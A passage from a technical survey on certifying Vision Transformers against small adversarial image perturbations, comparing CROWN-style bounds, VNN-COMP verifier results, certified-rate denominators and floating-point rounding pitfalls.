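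| Digits | Tokens | Radius | CROWN | Vertex-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 16 | 0.02 | 73.8 | 91.6 |
| 0 and 1 | 16 | 0.03 | 20.3 | 77.8 |
| 0 and 1 | 16 | 0.05 | 0.2 | 26.0 |
| 0 and 1 | 49 | 0.02 | 84.0 | 97.2 |
| 0 and 1 | 49 | 0.03 | 46.5 | 92.5 |
| All ten | 16 | 0.02 | 3.3 | 12.9 |
| All ten | 16 | 0.03 | 0.1 | 1.2 |

The most striking result, the rise from 20.3% to 77.8%, is for telling zeros from ones, which the network does with 99.2% accuracy. On all ten digits, accuracy is 87.5%, and a certificate needs nine positive margins instead of one. At 0.03, the average lower bound for ten digits rose from −30.8 to −7.4, but this large improvement produced hardly any certificates because most bounds were still far below zero.

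The gain of 57.5 points is an average over three training runs. When *Vertex-Softmax* resampled the runs, the gain ranged from 39 to 67 points. The baseline is plain CROWN, and the paper reports no α-CROWN results for the models in this table. α-CROWN's tuning improved on plain CROWN in the earlier tests on small attention blocks, so it might have achieved part of this gain too.

The next table covers the models with a residual connection and a feed-forward part, certified with the combination of CROWN and Vertex-CROWN described earlier. The rates are percentages of all images, and a misclassified image counts as uncertified.

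| Dataset | Token length | Accuracy | Radius | CROWN | Combined bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 32 | 70.8 | 0.01 | 45.6 | 48.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 32 | 70.8 | 0.02 | 5.6 | 14.0 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 32 | 70.8 | 0.03 | 0.0 | 5.8 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 16 | 67.2 | 0.02 | 9.6 | 25.2 |
| CIFAR-10 in greyscale | 32 | 34.6 | 0.005 | 12.6 | 15.0 |
| CIFAR-10 in greyscale | 32 | 34.6 | 0.01 | 0.4 | 2.6 |

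At radius 0.02, halving the token length and the number of heads raised the certified rate on Fashion-MNIST from 14.0% to 25.2% and reduced accuracy by 3.6 percentage points. A smaller network may therefore raise the certified rate more than a better bound would. The 14.0% is 70 of 500 images. Vertex-CROWN alone also certified 70, so adding plain CROWN did not certify any more images at this radius.

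### The competition benchmark

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) runs verifiers from different groups on machines of equal cost. *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (2023) records that the developers of α,β-CROWN proposed a Vision Transformer benchmark for that year's edition. The latest edition still used it, and Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report the results in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*.

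The benchmark has two CIFAR-10 networks, each with between 68,000 and 76,000 parameters and three attention heads. One has two layers, divides the image into four patches of 16 × 16 pixels, and classifies 59.8% of images correctly. The other has three layers, uses 16 patches of 8 × 8 pixels, and classifies 62.2% correctly. Verifiers are tested on 100 images per network, with a perturbation radius of 1/255 and a limit of 100 seconds per image.

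The next table shows how many images each tool certified, leaving out tools that certified none. For comparison, the last column gives each tool's count on a benchmark of CIFAR-100 convolutional networks with up to 3.8 million parameters.

| Tool | Vision Transformers, of 200 | CIFAR-100 networks, of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| ACT | 200 | 35 |
| α,β-CROWN | 123 | 127 |
| Vibecheck | 111 | 125 |
| PyRAT | 70 | 88 |
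| NeuralSAT | 63 | 104 |
| n2v | 20 | 0 |

ACT's perfect score is surprising given its other results, and Ladner and colleagues don't explain it. On the CIFAR-100 networks it certified about a quarter as many images as α,β-CROWN, and it came tenth overall. It also received ten penalties on other benchmarks, for wrong answers or missing counterexamples. ACT may have an unusually good method for attention or a bug that makes it accept everything.

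The competition can't settle whether ACT's certificates are correct, because it penalises a claim of robustness only if another tool produces a valid counterexample. The benchmark's designers had already removed the images for which they could find one. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) warned that this filtering may hide unsound verifiers. Until someone checks ACT's certificates independently, 123 is the safer figure for what verifiers can do on these networks.

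The competition doesn't require a proof to award points either. SobolBox, a tool that samples inputs to search for violations, earned points for 204 claims that a property holds, although its developer describes such claims as "high-confidence but unsound". The n2v toolbox also has a statistical mode, and Ladner and colleagues don't say whether its 20 results come from that mode. They name machine-checkable proofs for such claims as a long-term goal.

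### Which images count

A certified rate is a fraction, and the choice of denominator can change it considerably. Suppose a network classifies 600 of 1,000 images correctly. An attack breaks 100 of these, plain CROWN certifies 300, and a slower verifier certifies 123 of the remaining 200. All of these rates describe the same result:

| Denominator | Certified | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 images | 423 | 42.3% |
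| The 600 correctly classified images | 423 | 70.5% |
| The 500 that also withstand the attack | 423 | 84.6% |
| The 200 that plain CROWN can't certify either | 123 | 61.5% |

VNN-COMP uses the last of these denominators. The 61.5% is α,β-CROWN's real score, but the other numbers in the example are invented because the reports don't include the number of images the filter removed. The certified rate of the competition networks over all test images is therefore unknown.

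Denominators can also differ within one paper. At a radius of 0.02, *Vertex-Softmax* reports 14.3% for a complete MNIST model and 14.0% for the Fashion-MNIST model. The MNIST figure counts only correctly classified images, and since the model's accuracy is 74.9%, it corresponds to about 10.7% of all images. The Fashion-MNIST figure counts all images, and would be 19.6% if it counted only correctly classified ones.

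Selecting images by confidence has an even stronger effect. Shao and colleagues show that the certified rate approaches 100% when they keep only the images that the network classifies with high confidence. This is expected, because a confident prediction starts with a larger margin. A study could therefore report a much higher rate with the same network and verifier. A misclassified image can also have a valid certificate, which proves that its wrong label doesn't change under the allowed perturbations, so a reader should check that a study doesn't count such images as successes.

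### What an attack can add

The gap between the certified rate and the upper limit set by an attack is the share of cases that remain undecided. Without that limit, a low certified rate could mean either a fragile network or loose bounds.

Neither Shao and colleagues nor the image tables in *Vertex-Softmax* include such a limit. Shao and colleagues leave 76% of the IIIT5K images uncertified at a radius of 0.01, and a reader can't tell how many of those predictions an attacker could change. The VNN-COMP filter does use an attack, with 100 PGD steps from each of 1,000 starting points. After this filter, 77 images remain undecided for α,β-CROWN.

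Even a strong attack gives only an upper limit on the number of robust images, and the true number may be well below it. Another VNN-COMP benchmark tests this with networks built to contain hidden counterexamples. α,β-CROWN found valid counterexamples in 45 of the 60 cases. SuperSimple, a baseline that runs PGD followed by CROWN and α-CROWN, found none. A network that withstands PGD may therefore still have an adversarial example, though ordinary training is unlikely to produce one so hard to find.

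### Changes to the network

None of these three studies certifies a Vision Transformer with standard layer normalisation. Shao and colleagues leave out its division by the standard deviation, *Vertex-Softmax* leaves out normalisation altogether, and the competition networks use batch normalisation. During training, batch normalisation rescales each coordinate using averages over a group of images, but afterwards it uses stored averages. Each coordinate then goes through a fixed linear function plus a constant, which the verifier can bound exactly.

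Shao and colleagues also use ReLU in place of GELU. Such changes are legitimate if the simplified network is the one people will use. The safest check is to compare the file given to the verifier with the network in use, operation by operation.

### When rounding breaks a proof

In the usual 32-bit format, a computer keeps only about seven significant digits and rounds after nearly every operation. If it rounds a lower bound upwards, the result may no longer be a lower bound.

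In the earlier three-score softmax example, the exact minimum is $3/(e+2) = 0.63582\ldots$, which rounds to 0.636 at three decimal places. This is above the true minimum, so a verifier that reported 0.636 as a lower bound would be wrong.

Interval arithmetic fixes this by carrying a lower and an upper end through the calculation and rounding them outwards. With three decimal places, $e$ lies in $[2.718, 2.719]$, so the denominator lies in $[4.718, 4.719]$. Dividing 3 by the two ends and rounding outwards gives $[0.635, 0.636]$, so 0.635 is a sound lower bound.

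The version of the *Vertex-Softmax* solver that rounds in the safe direction encloses every exponential, numerator and denominator in an interval, divides, and keeps the smallest lower end among all the candidates. It never violated its bounds in 361 test problems.

Each rounding error is tiny, but a network verifier performs a huge number of operations. Suppose a lower bound starts at 1. The verifier subtracts $2^{-26}$, about $1.5 \times 10^{-8}$, for each of the 150,528 pixel values in a ViT-Base image, then subtracts a final penalty of 0.999.

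| Arithmetic | Effect of each small subtraction | Final bound |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | Lowers the bound by $2^{-26}$ | −0.0012 |
| 32-bit, rounded to nearest | None, because the result rounds back to 1 | 0.0010 |
| 32-bit, rounded down | Lowers the bound by $2^{-24}$ | −0.0080 |

In this example, ordinary rounding makes a certificate pass when it should fail. Rounding down is sound but makes the bound looser. Real programs usually add numbers in groups, which keeps the error far smaller than it is here, but a bound barely above zero may still be wrong.

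*Vertex-Softmax* therefore checked how many of its certificates had margins close to zero. Among the 500 Fashion-MNIST images at a radius of 0.02, no certified margin was below $10^{-4}$. A false certificate is unlikely but possible, because these results come from ordinary floating-point arithmetic and the paper doesn't bound the rounding error of the whole calculation. The interval version covers only the softmax step.

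Shao and colleagues build on DeepPoly, which Singh and colleagues designed to stay sound under rounding. But Shao's group wrote its own implementation in PyTorch and doesn't say whether it keeps this protection. PyRAT's developers claim that their competition tool is sound under floating-point arithmetic, but only when it runs on a CPU.

Rounding also affects the network itself. A certificate normally applies to the network as an exact mathematical function, but the network in use rounds its calculations, and the result can depend on the hardware and the order of operations. If the true margin is extremely small, the computed prediction could change even though the certificate is correct. A complete guarantee requires either a margin larger than the network's rounding error or a proof about the rounded calculation.

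Earlier editions of VNN-COMP accepted counterexamples whose inputs broke the specification slightly, so a proof of robustness and a counterexample to it could both count as correct. Since 2026, the input has to lie exactly within the allowed set, and a fixed program computes the network's output. If that output misses the condition for a counterexample by at most $10^{-4}$, the tool that submitted it still gets its points, but the organisers don't use the counterexample to penalise other tools.

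### How large the certified networks are

ViT-Base has about 86 million parameters, more than 1,100 times as many as either competition network. Dosovitskiy and colleagues also introduced two larger models, with 307 million and 632 million parameters.

| Network | Layers | Tokens or patches | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST models in *Vertex-Softmax* | 1 | 16 | Not stated |
| VNN-COMP networks | 2 and 3 | 4 and 16 | 68,000 to 76,000 |
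| Text reader of Shao and colleagues | 5 | 81 | 700,000 |
| ViT-Base | 12 | 197 | 86 million |

The number of attention scores grows even faster than the number of parameters. The larger competition network has fewer than 3,000 scores, compared with about 5.6 million in ViT-Base.

Parameter count alone is a poor guide to difficulty, though. In the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN solved all 18 cases for VGG-16, a convolutional network with 138 million parameters. In some of those cases a single pixel can change, and in others all 150,528 input values can. α,β-CROWN also solved 20 of 21 cases in the competition's image-generation benchmark, which has networks of up to 68 million parameters, some containing Vision Transformers. But only five input numbers vary in that benchmark, so a verifier can split their ranges directly.
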